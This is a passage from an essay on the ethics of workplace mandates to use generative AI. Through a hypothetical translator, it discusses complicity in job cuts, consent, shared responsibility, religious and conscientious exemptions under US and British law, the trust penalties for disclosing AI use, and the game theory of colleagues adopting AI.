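Most pressure at work is milder and only reduces blame, as in Lepora and Goodin's formula. De Fine Licht cites a survey by Liebscher and colleagues in which workers who felt less safe raising problems sent more poor AI-generated work, though the survey couldn't show which caused which. He argues that it is unfair to hold someone who can't safely call a deadline impossible to the same standard as someone who can.

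### Does agreeing count if refusing costs a job?

Suppose the agency asks each translator to sign a form agreeing to use the drafts, and Judit signs. If the agency offered an extra €2 a page for signing, she could have refused and carried on as before, so her signature is good evidence of consent. If it hired her to translate from scratch and will now dismiss anyone who doesn't sign, it is threatening to take away a job she already has, so her signature mainly shows that she needs the job.

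A harder case is a graduate who applies for a post that the agency openly advertised as correcting AI drafts. She would otherwise be unemployed, but the agency didn't cause that and takes nothing from her by offering the post. Her consent seems valid, at least if she could look for other jobs. If every agency in the country offers only this kind of work, she may still consent to this job, but her acceptance is no evidence that translators are happy with the arrangement.

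Sometimes workers get AI tools without being asked. Microsoft has bundled its AI assistant, Copilot, with Word and Excel, and Julie Carpenter, who studies how people interact with AI, told Bekele that such integrations are "an interesting form of consent collapse". A translator doesn't agree to use AI just by opening a Word file, but she is still responsible for what she does with any suggestions that appear.

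Employers could reply that people often come to like a tool they were made to try. CUHK Business School describes research at a large Chinese online education company, where an AI tool suggested teachers for prospective students' trial classes. The researchers made sales staff use the tool for a limited time to evaluate it fairly, and were surprised when this led staff to keep using it. If people freely keep using a tool, being made to try it probably did them little harm, but that doesn't show they consented at the time.

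Permanent mandates may also be worse than temporary ones. According to Slashdot, a report co-written by Arvind Karunakaran, who studies management at Stanford, found that mandates may raise productivity at first, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and disengaged, and look for ways to comply mindlessly.

Consent matters less to the complicity objection than it might seem, because Judit can't consent on behalf of a colleague who will lose a post. De Fine Licht makes a similar point about teams that agree to exchange rough AI drafts. Their agreement may make it acceptable to give one another extra work, but it doesn't cover clients or patients, who haven't agreed. Judit would be more responsible for the harm to her colleagues if she consented freely, but they would lose just as much either way.

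### The willing user and the reluctant one

Suppose the agency announces its mandate in June. Judit gives in and starts using the drafts. Her colleague Péter has used them happily since March and never reads the announcement. From June on, they correct the same number of pages and do the same harm.

Péter can't offer the mandate as an excuse, because it wasn't why he used the tool. His use may have been justified from June, since he would have lost his job by refusing, but that was luck, and it doesn't justify his use before then. Judit, unlike Péter, would have carried on translating from scratch if the agency had let her.

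That doesn't always make the reluctant user less to blame. Suppose Péter has looked at the Danish evidence and honestly concluded that using AI doesn't eliminate anyone's job, while Judit is convinced it does. Only Judit is then taking part in something she believes is harming her colleagues. If she can't safely refuse, the mandate may still justify what she does. But if she could refuse with little risk to herself and merely feels bad about using the tool, she may be more to blame than Péter.

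Reluctance is also easy to claim. Judit's is more convincing if she stops using the drafts once the agency no longer requires them, or doesn't use them for private work at weekends.

### Sharing responsibility without sharing blame

Responsibility involves more than Judit's blame. In 2006 the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that holding individuals liable for what they have done isn't enough to deal with injustices that many people produce together. As Buddeberg explains, people can escape liability by saying they didn't know enough, they were working for somebody else, or competition left them powerless. People in Judit's agency could make all these excuses.

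Young wanted to keep liability but supplement it with what she called the social connection model. On this model, everyone whose actions help maintain an injustice shares responsibility for overcoming it, whether or not they are to blame. In industrial exploitation, that includes governments, manufacturers, consumers and even the exploited workers. People's responsibilities vary with their position and power. Victims may have little power, but they have a strong motive to change things, know the conditions from experience, and have connections with one another.

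Buddeberg applies the model to AI. Her main examples are warehouse workers whose employers use AI to monitor them and people who prepare training data for low pay on short contracts. She compares the data workers' conditions with those in the sweatshops Young discussed. She also mentions the risk of massive job losses and devalued qualifications. She thinks injustices connected with AI are harder to fight than those connected with cheap clothes, partly because people in many fields can hardly avoid using AI. She isn't optimistic about fighting the largest technology companies, but argues that the duty to oppose injustice doesn't depend mainly on the chance of success. Judit therefore can't excuse herself just by saying that a protest would probably fail.

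The social connection model suits someone under a mandate because she can share responsibility without having caused any cuts, and she doesn't have to refuse the drafts. Her responsibility is to work with others to change the agency's policy. But the model applies only to injustice, so the objector still has to show that the cuts are unjust and not merely harmful. It also gives Judit little guidance on how much she has to do. A translator who already fears for her job might fairly resent being told that she shares responsibility for saving it. Young recognised that victims often depend on more privileged people for support, and Judit could reasonably expect her manager to take the larger risks.

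### Who controls what

De Fine Licht is more specific about what managers and workers should each do, though he writes about bad work rather than lost jobs. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks adequate but lacks the substance the task needs. In the survey by Liebscher and colleagues, 52.5% of full-time American desk workers had sent some AI-generated work that they considered low-effort, poor or unhelpful. In the previous month, 37.6% had received some, and those recipients estimated that they lost about 3.3 hours a month to it.

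De Fine Licht points out that bad output doesn't show how hard anyone tried, although the word "workslop" suggests laziness. A conscientious worker may produce workslop because she has too little time or doesn't know the subject well enough to spot the errors. Managers control much of this, since they set deadlines and workloads, choose what to reward, provide training and decide who corrects the mistakes. Workers can often decide how carefully to check the output, whether to disclose that they used AI, and whether to warn people about an impossible deadline.

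He concludes that passing on workslop is wrong if it puts a substantial extra burden on others that the worker could have prevented without excessive sacrifice. It is permissible if the harm is minor or working conditions make it unavoidable. In rare cases it may be required, for instance to prevent a serious breakdown in other work, as long as it doesn't put outsiders at grave risk.

The same reasoning applies to job cuts, except that Judit has much more control over the quality of her translations than over the agency's staffing. A mandate therefore excuses her part in the cuts more than it would excuse a careless translation. The table applies this reasoning to everyone involved in introducing the drafts.

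| | Main decisions | Usual excuse | When the excuse is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the tool works and how to sell it | Customers decide whom to dismiss | The developer markets the tool as a way to cut staff |
| Executive | Whether to impose the tool and what to do with the savings | Rivals would undercut the agency | The agency could keep the posts and still compete |
| Manager | Targets, deadlines, training and checking | The order came from above | The manager chose a target that leaves no time for checking |
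| Translator | How carefully to check and what to report | Refusing would cost her the job | She could object or check more carefully at little cost |

These shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100%. The executive can be fully responsible for imposing the drafts while Judit is still fully responsible for checking a dose when she has time.

The executive's decision also has by far the largest effect on jobs, for the same reason that a department head's decision to make the drafts the default has a large effect.

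Developers are further from the cuts, but they influence how much choice people have about using their tools. Bekele cites research by Nolwenn Maudet, Anaëlle Beignon and Thomas Thibault, who found that companies including Google and Adobe give AI features the most valuable space on the screen and make them easy to trigger but difficult to switch off. These design choices make developers partly responsible for accidental or half-hearted use, but not for a manager's decision to set a quota.

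Vague instructions can hide responsibility from the people who give them. De Fine Licht describes experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people were much more willing to let a machine cheat for them when they could give it a general goal instead of explicitly telling it to cheat. He thinks something similar may stop workers noticing the burdens their AI-generated work creates, though he warns that deliberate cheating is only partly comparable. It might also affect executives, since one who demands 20% more pages "using AI" never has to tell anyone to skip the checks.

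### Which jobs speak well of AI

Glassdoor, where people anonymously review their employers, analysed reviewers' comments about AI. Company leaders were the most favourable group, with 67% of their comments positive, according to Allwork.Space's *Workers Are Turning Against AI At Work, Especially Women* (2026). Software architects, sales managers, product managers, recruiters and data analysts were also among the most positive. Insurance claims adjusters were the most hostile, with 98% of their comments negative. Writers, journalists, accountants, designers, customer service staff and IT workers were also highly critical. Across all jobs, the share of positive comments fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026, when 53% were negative.

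Merchant (2026), in *Why office workers are turning against AI*, argues that these attitudes largely reflect power. People like AI at work if they can decide when to use it and feel safe from replacement and surveillance. He adds that bosses are unlikely to be disciplined for errors in an AI-written memo, while accountants and customer service workers have to answer for their mistakes. Reviews quoted by Claims Journal (2026) fit this explanation. Reviewers complain of employers "tracking and forcing individual AI usage" and of spending 15 to 20 minutes correcting AI's mistakes because supervisors don't verify anything.

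Power probably isn't the whole explanation. Leaders may like the profits, since 44% of favourable comments were about the company benefiting from the AI boom. Among Generation Z, 42% of men's comments were positive, compared with 21% of women's, and differences in occupation and industry couldn't explain the gap. Broken promises also seem to matter. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reports that 27.5% of AI-related reviews were negative at companies whose leaders talked about AI more than they put it into practice, compared with 7.2% at companies that concentrated on practice.

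The Glassdoor reviews also can't show how many workers are required to use AI. Among detailed negative comments, 20% mentioned replacement and 14% objected to employers forcing AI tools on people, but these are shares of complaints from people who chose to write a review. The findings are more useful as a warning that an executive who enjoys using AI, partly because she can ignore it whenever she likes, may badly misjudge how a translator with a quota feels about it.

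### Blaming users for decisions made above them

Suppose a publisher gives a freelance translator ten days for a novel that would normally take three months, and tells her to start from an AI draft. Readers find the result wooden and attack her online. She is the obvious person to blame because her name is on the title page, but the publisher set the schedule. De Fine Licht borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from Elish (2016) for cases like this, where a person takes the blame for a failure partly outside their control, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash.

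Tech Policy Press raised the concern that blaming users gets in the way of systemic change. That is a good reason for campaigners to concentrate on employers, but it doesn't show that users are never at fault. Tech Policy Press itself says courts have rightly penalised lawyers who cited false information generated by AI.

Employers can make the confusion worse by presenting an AI system as a member of staff. Fortune (2026) describes research at the consulting firm BCG in which people were 7% more worried about being replaced, and 10% less trusting of how their employer would use AI, when AI was presented this way. Kropp, one of the researchers, recommends defining the AI's role clearly so that employees take responsibility for their own mistakes, including any they make when using the AI.

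### Treating an order as a complete excuse

A worker who was told to use AI still bears some responsibility for using it. If an order always removed responsibility, everyone from Judit to the directors could blame someone above them or the agency's rivals, and nobody would have a reason to change anything.

The strength of the excuse depends on what the employer threatened. An Accenture consultant who uses AI to win a promotion is pursuing a gain, so she can't plead necessity, as someone at IgniteTech could. Noella Williams had a better excuse than an ambitious consultant or a translator who only wants to please her boss, because she couldn't have met her workload without AI. If she had quietly produced eight posts a day instead of 15, she would probably have lost her job sooner.

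Orders also usually leave the worker some choices. If the agency tells Judit to use a certain number of tokens a week, she could finish a translation herself and then ask the system to look for missing words. She would meet the quota without finishing more pages, though she would add to the developer's usage figures. If the agency tells her to correct 40 pages of drafts a day, she can't avoid finishing more pages, but she can tell her manager in writing that this leaves no time to check the safety warnings. She can also choose not to report a colleague who is secretly translating from scratch, since no quota requires it.

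If a translator could protect clients by sending an email, at no real risk to herself, she has little excuse for not sending it. If the last translator who complained lost his job, her silence is much easier to forgive, and the responsibility for speaking up falls more heavily on the manager. Some workers have safer ways to object, such as through a union that negotiates limits on mandates or through a legal exemption. *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that David Durman, a University of Kentucky administrator, obtained an exemption under a law protecting religious beliefs.

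## May a worker refuse on grounds of conscience?

Durman got the idea from Erin Maus, a software engineer whose employer had excused her from using AI a few months earlier. Each asked for an accommodation, a change an employer makes to a worker's duties because of the worker's religious or comparable beliefs. Both employers agreed, so no judge considered either request. The cases therefore set no legal precedent, and another employer could refuse an identical request.

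### Erin Maus and David Durman

Maus, who works in North Carolina for a large technology and entertainment company, is a Unitarian Universalist. Her religion has no creed and stresses the worth of every person. In April 2026 she asked the company to excuse her from using AI because of ethical and environmental objections that she connected with her faith. She had consulted an employment lawyer and her local minister for help with her request, according to the Business Insider story quoted in Religion Clause's *Will Next Battles for Religious Accommodation Be Objections To AI?* (2026). The company granted the request in mid-May.

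Futurism reports that Maus now writes and reviews her code by hand. The Unitarian Universalist Association was still working out a policy on AI, so she relied on her own convictions rather than church teaching. She said she finished her tasks as quickly as a colleague who used AI. Her comparison covers only two people, and METR's later trial suggests that AI now speeds up many programmers. If her colleagues became much faster than her, the company might find the exemption harder to accept.

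Durman is a 45-year-old research administrator whose work includes editing grant applications. He has been a humanist for about 30 years, which for him means a belief system without gods, centred on human wellbeing and responsibility for one's own choices. The University of Kentucky was encouraging its staff to use AI but hadn't required him to, and he wanted an exemption before it did. A lawyer from the American Humanist Association helped him write to the university in August. According to Osmonbekov, the two of them met university officials in September to discuss how sincere his views were. The university approved the request on 25 September.

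He gave two kinds of reason. One concerns his own character. He thinks he develops as a moral person by working through problems and dealing with people. *Man Granted Religious Exemption Against Using AI at Work* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes him as saying that handing over this labour "is undercutting my ability to be a moral actor". He doesn't object to autocorrect, which does much less of his thinking for him.

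His other reasons concern harm to other people. In a statement quoted in *Atheist wins “religious exemption” to get out of using AI at work* (Mehta, 2026), Durman said that AI interferes with people's ability to earn a living, damages the environment and steals human creativity. He said he couldn't in good conscience "partake in the use and proliferation of this technology", which is very close to the complicity objection.

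The exemption excuses Durman only from personally using AI to do his work. He may still have to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through websites that run on it (Mollman, 2026, *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?*). The university may review such arrangements as the technology and employees' duties change.

### What an American worker has to show

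Both requests relied on Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which requires employers with at least 15 staff to accommodate an employee's religious beliefs and practices unless this would cause undue hardship. It doesn't protect freelancers, who make up a large share of translators. The National Law Review divides the analysis into three questions: whether the employee sincerely holds a religious belief, whether the belief conflicts with a workplace rule, and whether the employer can resolve the conflict.

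Suppose Judit's agency were American and she asked it to excuse her from the drafts.

#### Is the belief sincere, and is it religious?

Sincerity is usually the easiest part to show. A believer who sometimes breaks a rule may still believe in it. But the law firm Seyfarth notes that an employer could reasonably ask questions if an employee used AI to write her request to be exempt from using it. Avoiding chatbots at home too would help Judit's case. Durman, for example, turns off the AI features in his Google searches.

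The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, defines "religious" broadly to include moral and ethical beliefs that a person holds as strongly as others hold traditional religious ones. Former EEOC chair Jenny Yang says the protection extends even to a belief that only one person holds, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern*.

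Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI doesn't forbid Catholics to use it, as the law firm Stinson notes, but a Catholic may sincerely believe that her faith does. An employer therefore can't reject her request to be excused from using AI just because the Pope hasn't forbidden it. Corporate Compliance Insights cites a vaccination case in which an appeal court let a Christian's claim proceed even though many other Christians had accepted the vaccine.

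#### Does it conflict with the job?

Judit's belief plainly conflicts with an order from the agency to correct drafts. But if the agency only recommends this, she can decline, and there may be nothing to accommodate. Durman might have lost in court on this point, since nobody had told him to use AI, but his university was free to give him more than the law required.

#### Would the exemption cost too much?

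Until recently, many courts let an employer refuse a religious accommodation that would cost more than a trifling amount. The Supreme Court rejected that standard in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about a Christian postal worker who wouldn't deliver parcels on Sundays. An employer must now show that the accommodation would result in "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of ...". Extra work for colleagues counts only if it affects the business, and colleagues' dislike of the worker's religion doesn't count.

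Suppose the drafts let each translator finish 10% more pages. An agency with 100 translators would lose roughly a tenth of one salary by exempting Judit, and it would struggle to call that loss substantial. If the drafts instead tripled everyone else's output, each exemption would cost about two-thirds of a salary. Thirty exemptions would cost the equivalent of 20 salaries, and the agency would have a much better case for calling that loss substantial. If it had hired Judit only to correct drafts, exempting her would leave her with no duties.

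A worker is therefore most likely to win an exemption in workplaces where AI saves little labour, which are also those where it threatens the fewest jobs.

Neither American nor British courts seem to have ruled yet on whether a worker may refuse to use generative AI because of a belief. Scholars had hardly discussed the question either, according to *Assessing Employee Legal Protections* (2025). The nearest American case concerns a West Virginia coal miner who in 2012 objected on religious grounds to a hand scanner that recorded his attendance. HR Dive reports that he lost his job and eventually won more than half a million dollars in damages. The mine already let workers with injured hands type a number into a keypad, so it could easily have let him do the same. An employer that has bought AI to change how everybody works can't always offer such an easy alternative.

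### Why an objection about jobs may not qualify

Suppose Judit writes to her manager, "You cut one post for every ten of us who use the drafts, and I won't help to put my colleagues out of work." This may be a good moral argument, but it probably isn't a religious belief. Osmonbekov notes that the EEOC distinguishes religious beliefs from personal preferences and political or economic views. Her letter combines a prediction about staffing with a moral rule that people of every religion and none accept.

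The law on military service drew this distinction earlier. In *Welsh v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court allowed a man to refuse the draft because of moral beliefs that he didn't call religious, but the main opinion excluded people who objected to war only on grounds of policy, pragmatism or expediency. The EEOC took its broad definition of religion partly from that case. The American Humanist Association's communications director told Mehta that Durman's request resembled conscientious objection in wartime. By that comparison, a worker like Judit would have trouble, because her objection to the drafts would disappear if her manager proved that nobody would lose a job, while Durman's worry about his moral development would remain.

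A request that raises an economic concern can still qualify if the concern is part of a wider system of belief. Durman also mentioned people's livelihoods, but as part of a humanism he had held for 30 years. Two translators could give the same reason for refusing the same draft, and only the one whose reason came from a recognisable belief system would get an exemption. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, in *Why Tolerate Religion?* (2013), argues that there is no good moral reason to favour religious conscience over other kinds. Judit's case supports his argument, since her colleagues' jobs matter as much to her as humanism does to Durman. She might do better to raise the issue together with her colleagues, because labour law separately protects workers who act as a group.

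### The British test

In Great Britain the Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. The usual test comes from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), in which an appeal tribunal held that a manager's belief in a moral duty to fight climate change could qualify. A protected belief must:

- be genuine
- be a belief, and not just an opinion based on the information available at present
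- concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour
- be reasonably cogent, serious, cohesive and important
- be worthy of respect in a democratic society, and compatible with human dignity and other people's rights.

Judit's prediction that the agency will cut ten posts looks like an opinion based on present information. She would have a stronger case if she claimed a general belief that humans should do the work of interpreting one another, and showed that she lives by it. The climate case helps her a little, because the manager's belief was also based on evidence that could change.

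In 2020 an employment tribunal held that ethical veganism qualified as a protected belief. The claimant, Jordi Casamitjana, would walk for up to an hour instead of taking a bus that might hit insects. The "AI vegans" in Georgia Tech's comparison could cite his case, though other tribunals needn't follow it. A worker who refuses AI drafts at work but uses a chatbot to write her Christmas cards would be unlikely to succeed.

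*Gray v Mulberry* (2019) is a worse sign for creative workers. An employee of the handbag company refused to sign a contract giving the company rights in her work, and said she believed that people had a moral right to own what they created. The tribunal accepted that she was sincere but found her belief not cohesive enough for legal protection, and she lost her appeals. A translator who refused to use AI because developers had trained it on her colleagues' work without their consent might face the same difficulty.

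British workers also have no general right to an accommodation for their beliefs. Judit would probably have to argue that the mandate was indirect discrimination, meaning a rule that applies to everyone but puts people with her belief at a particular disadvantage. The agency could defend the rule as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, such as meeting clients' deadlines. She might have to show that the rule disadvantages others who share her belief, so a worker whose objection few or no others share may be better off in America.

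### Does an exemption help anybody else?

If Judit gets her exemption and 90 of her colleagues keep using the drafts, her refusal may or may not protect anyone's job, depending on how the agency rearranges the work.

Swapping tasks between translators is the easiest way for the agency to accommodate Judit, but also the least likely to help her colleagues. If the manager gives Judit's washing-machine manuals to Péter, who corrects AI drafts of them, and gives her contracts that everyone translates from scratch anyway, the agency gets through as many pages as before. It needs no more translators than if she had used the drafts herself. If the manager instead lowers her target and leaves the rest of the work undone, her slower output may help to keep a post open, just as it would if she had been free to refuse all along.

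This ought to bother someone who refuses mainly out of concern for other people's livelihoods. It wouldn't bother Durman if he cared only about his moral development, since he can do his own thinking whatever his colleagues do.

#### Keeping one's hands clean

Judit might reply that she never expected to save a job and just doesn't want to be the one who does this. Williams made this argument from integrity with his example of George the chemist, and an exemption suits it well. But she may still be more complicit than she hopes, because she still works for the agency and may have asked her manager to pass the manuals to a colleague, knowing that the colleague would use AI.

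Doctors who object to abortion face the same problem when they have to refer a patient to someone who will perform one. Some accept referral as a fair compromise, and others regard it as taking part. Durman's exemption settles the question in practice, because he has to work with colleagues who use AI. An accommodation won't help anyone who thinks even this is complicity, and that person needs a different job.

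#### Refusing as a protest

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), distinguished conscientious refusal from civil disobedience. Civil disobedience is a public appeal that aims to change a law or policy. Someone who conscientiously refuses an order may not be trying to change it, and may be content for everyone else to go on obeying it.

Durman's request was a refusal in this sense. He said he wasn't trying to affect other people's work. His request still had some public effect because newspapers reported it, and Maus's case had already prompted his own. Only two exemptions are known, but a few uneasy workers may have learned from them that they could ask.

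An exemption can also weaken a protest. If the agency quietly excuses Judit, the mandate stays in force for the other 99 translators, and management no longer has to argue with the person who objected most. She could ask her manager to give every translator the same choice. If he will exempt only her, she can accept and keep arguing, but she shouldn't tell colleagues that she has won them anything.

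#### Respecting a conscience that may be mistaken

The best argument for exemptions applies even if Judit is wrong about the harm. Suppose her manager has read the Danish evidence and thinks the drafts harm nobody. He can still see that she would feel she had betrayed her colleagues every time she opened one. Making a person do what she believes is seriously wrong is bad for her even if she is mistaken, and he can avoid it by accepting a few late manuals.

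This gives managers a reason to exempt people with sincere moral objections, whether or not those objections legally count as religious. Judit's colleagues don't thereby have a reason to join her, because it leaves open whether the drafts are harmful. It also wouldn't cover a translator who refuses to work with a Muslim colleague, however sincerely he objects, since the colleague he would hurt has done nothing to deserve it.

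### Colleagues who do the extra work, and clients who wait

If every translator has to produce 1,650 pages a year with the drafts and Judit produces 1,500 without them, her colleagues have to do the other 150. Divided among 99 colleagues, that is about a page and a half each. In a team of three, her two colleagues would each have 75 extra pages, or more than two weeks' work. If she refuses the drafts for her colleagues' sake, it would be strange to leave two of them with that much extra work.

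Leiter is sceptical of exemptions that shift burdens onto other people, whether the objector's reasons are religious or not. But the agency decides who bears the burden. It could accept 150 fewer pages, or pay to have them done. Judit could also offer to take the jobs her colleagues like least, such as handwritten letters that the software can't read. If the manager gives her work to the others to make her unpopular, he is more to blame for their lost weekends than she is.

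The more a client needs the work, the stronger their complaint when a worker refuses it. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in a 2006 article on medicine that people who won't provide legal, beneficial care because it conflicts with their values shouldn't be doctors. Few translations matter as much as medical care. A manufacturer that waits three more days for a manual is inconvenienced, and Judit can reasonably ask it to accept that. The hospital patient who needs his medication instructions within the hour can't wait, so any exemption she has should let her set it aside for him. If a colleague is free, she should pass the job on at once, without stopping to explain her principles.

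### Penalties for refusing and penalties for using

Workers who refuse to use AI can lose their jobs or miss promotions. IgniteTech dismissed people who resisted AI, and Accenture has made its use a condition of promotion for senior staff. In a 2026 American Psychological Association survey, which Osmonbekov cites, 37% of workers had a milder fear, that they would fall behind their colleagues if they didn't use AI.

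Using AI can damage a career too. In experiments published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026, Samuel Meyers, a doctoral student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and his colleagues told supervisors whether an employee had used AI and asked whether they would trust the employee's report. The supervisors weren't judging the quality of the work. According to Tangermann's *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (2026), employees who hadn't used AI had a 68% chance of earning their trust, compared with 24% for those who had.

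The size of the penalty depended on company policy. Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the science site Hayadan, reports that it remained where the employer merely allowed AI, but that explicit encouragement weakened it until it was no longer statistically significant. Dolan (2026), in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*, also says that AI use harmed career evaluations unless company policy explicitly encouraged it. By contrast, Tangermann writes that the penalty persists even where employers encourage AI. A penalty that isn't statistically significant may still exist, though, so encouragement may not remove it completely.

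These were experiments, and a manager who has read Judit's translations for ten years knows much more about her than whether she used a chatbot. But the direction of the result isn't a fluke. Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) found in 13 earlier experiments that people, including supervisors, professors and analysts, were trusted less when they disclosed their use of AI. In the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, Schilke says trust falls even further when somebody else exposes the use. Péter therefore has a selfish reason to keep quiet about the drafts, but a bigger reason to disclose them if he expects somebody to find out.

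Judit may gain from refusing, at least in an office that permits AI but doesn't require it. If her manager trusts her more because she works from scratch, she needn't think she is making a sacrifice and her colleagues needn't admire her for one, but her argument against the AI drafts is no weaker.

She can expect much less goodwill once the agency starts pushing AI, because Péter will then lose less trust for using it and her manager will have a new reason to regard her as difficult. A written exemption should protect her from dismissal for refusing the drafts. But if her manager passes her over for promotion and says that Péter is simply faster, she may find it hard to prove that her beliefs played a part.

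## How do workers' choices affect one another, and what can they do together?

A written exemption would protect Judit, but the other 99 translators would still have to use the drafts. Each translator who adopts AI can make it harder for the rest to refuse, but if enough of them refuse, they may be able to make the agency change its terms.

### How adoption spreads

Suppose the agency hasn't ordered anyone to use the drafts. Péter starts using them in March and tells the woman at the next desk how much time they save him, so she tries them too. By June ten people are finishing 10% more pages, and the manager raises everyone's target from 1,500 pages a year to 1,600. A client notices that its manuals arrive sooner and asks for a discount. By Christmas, a translator who works from scratch is missing her target, costs more per page than her colleagues and has to explain herself in meetings,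 though none of the others meant to put pressure on her.

The best evidence is about colleagues copying one another. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, when they could start using Copilot CLI, an AI tool that carries out programming tasks from typed instructions. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, checked whether each engineer's colleagues had used it in the previous two weeks. An engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had used it than if none had. At that rate, a 2% chance of trying it in a given week would become about 6%. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's own manager had used it.

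This doesn't prove that engineers copied one another, because engineers under one senior manager may also do similar work and hear the same encouragement. Murphy-Hill and colleagues did compare people in the same week and the same broad division, and adjusted for seniority and earlier use of AI. In the earlier Copilot trial, Dillon and colleagues found that coworkers' access had almost no effect. But even in the teams with the most access, only 37% of a worker's close coworkers had it on average, so the trial may have been unable to detect an effect. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025) describes earlier findings on the influence of teams and employers as mixed.

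Adoption figures also don't show whether people use a tool out of enthusiasm or fear. In LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026), the psychologist Cat Hicks describes one workplace where people see colleagues adopting a tool and feel safe to learn it, and another where they think "if I don't do this, I'm going to look like a fool". In the short term, both can have the same number of users. In *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026), a study of designers, enthusiasts won colleagues over by demonstrating how they worked, while managers reported having to "push" reluctant staff, including some who objected on ethical grounds.

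Usage targets can make AI look more popular than it is. *When Less Is More* (2026) studied a firm that gave staff a target for AI use and then lowered it branch by branch. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Sales staff, the only group with individual performance figures, sold 7% more. If Judit's manager shows her a chart of rising AI use to make her feel left behind, part of the rise may come from colleagues making repeated or off-task queries to meet a target.

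Social pressure can also discourage people from using AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), people doing a categorisation task followed an AI's recommendations 14% less often when a human resources specialist could see that they relied on the AI, even though their answers got worse. There is much less evidence about clients. Many translators report falling rates, but researchers don't seem to have measured how far one translator's use of AI lowers other translators' rates.

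Small differences between people can decide how far a tool spreads. In a model Henley describes in a blog post, each person adopts a tool once enough others have, so each new adopter may bring in another. In a team of ten translators, for example, the first might use AI drafts whatever anyone else does, the second once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up using them. But if the second translator would wait for two colleagues instead of one, none of the other nine follows the first.

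This can change the expected effect of Judit's own choice. If each adopter persuades half a colleague on average, and those colleagues persuade others at the same rate, one adoption leads to two in total, counting the first. That doubles her expected effect from 0.1 of a post to 0.2. But if 90 colleagues already use the drafts and the other nine never will, she has nobody left to persuade.

### Two freelancers and one client

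Translators may all foresee the outcome and still be unable to prevent it. Suppose Judit and Péter are freelancers who share all of one client's work. The table shows their monthly incomes from the client in thousands of euros, with Judit's first.

| | Péter refuses AI | Péter adopts AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judit refuses AI | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Judit adopts AI | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both translate from scratch, they earn €3,000 each. If only Judit uses AI, she translates more pages and takes some of Péter's work, so she earns €4,000 and he earns €1,000. If both use it, neither has an advantage, but the client cuts its rates and they earn €2,000 each.

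If Péter refuses to use AI tools, Judit earns €4,000 by adopting them and €3,000 by refusing. If he adopts them, she earns €2,000 by adopting them and €1,000 by refusing. She therefore earns more by adopting them, whatever he does, and the same is true for him. They both adopt them and earn €2,000 each, although they would have earned €3,000 each if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

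The no-difference reply fails here because Judit's adoption costs Péter €2,000 a month whether he adopts or not. The dilemma is the same with 100 translators. Suppose each adoption still earns the adopter €1,000 and costs the others €2,000 in total, or about €20 each. If all 100 adopt, each gains €1,000 from their own adoption and loses €2,000 from the others' adoptions, so each again ends up with €2,000 instead of €3,000.

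I made these numbers up, and they don't fit every workplace. The Danish chatbot users, for instance, don't seem to have gained much by starting before their colleagues. The dilemma is more likely among people who compete directly. At the *Idaho Statesman*, a newspaper owned by McClatchy, reporters can put their names on versions of their stories that an AI tool has repackaged. According to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026), they worry that anyone who refuses will fall behind in page views, which managers track. If they all refused, none of them would fall behind the others.

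Judit and Péter could promise each other to refuse to use AI, but each would still earn more by breaking the promise. They are more likely to keep it if they expect to go on working for the same client. Suppose each refuses until the other uses AI, and then uses it for good. If Judit breaks the arrangement, she gains €1,000 this month and loses €1,000 in every later month. She does better to keep it as long as there is always more than a 50% chance that the work will last another month. But this works only if Péter can tell whether she is using AI, which is difficult in a large profession where many people hide it.

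They could also sign an agreement under which anyone who uses AI pays a €1,500 penalty. Adopting AI alone would then bring in €2,500 instead of €4,000, and adopting it after the other had would bring in €500 instead of €2,000. Each would do better to refuse AI, whatever the other did.

#### When both gain from AI

Now suppose the client keeps its page rate and sends more work when both translators use AI, so that they earn €5,000 each.

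| | Péter refuses AI | Péter adopts AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judit refuses AI | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Judit adopts AI | 4, 1 | 5, 5 |

Whatever the other does, each still does better by adopting, but their interests no longer conflict, because adopting together is now best for both. If Péter has adopted, Judit's refusal would cost him €1,000. The same would be true, with smaller gains, for any joint income above €4,000. Between €3,000 and €4,000, both would still be better off adopting together than refusing together.

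The two tables have the same software but differ in who gets the gains. The client or employer usually decides that, but workers can bargain over it, so translators have good reason to argue less about whether to use the drafts and more about the terms. But the second table covers only Judit and Péter, and solving their problem doesn't help a graduate who would have got her first job doing the work they now do.

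### What workers owe one another before there is a rule

In the first table, if Péter has already adopted AI, Judit would lose €1,000 by refusing, and Péter would gain €2,000 because he would get some of her work. It would be strange if solidarity required her to subsidise the colleague who is undercutting her. Colleagues who haven't agreed on anything can't fairly expect one of them to bear that cost alone, though they may admire someone who does.

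They can reasonably expect her to refuse if enough others will. But everyone may be privately willing and still wait for someone else to start. Judit could avoid this with a pledge that takes effect only once enough people have signed. If the agency will cut ten posts when 60 of its 100 translators have adopted AI tools, 41 refusers are enough to prevent the cuts. A translator who signs a pledge that needs 41 names loses almost nothing if only 30 people sign, and nobody has to be the first to refuse.

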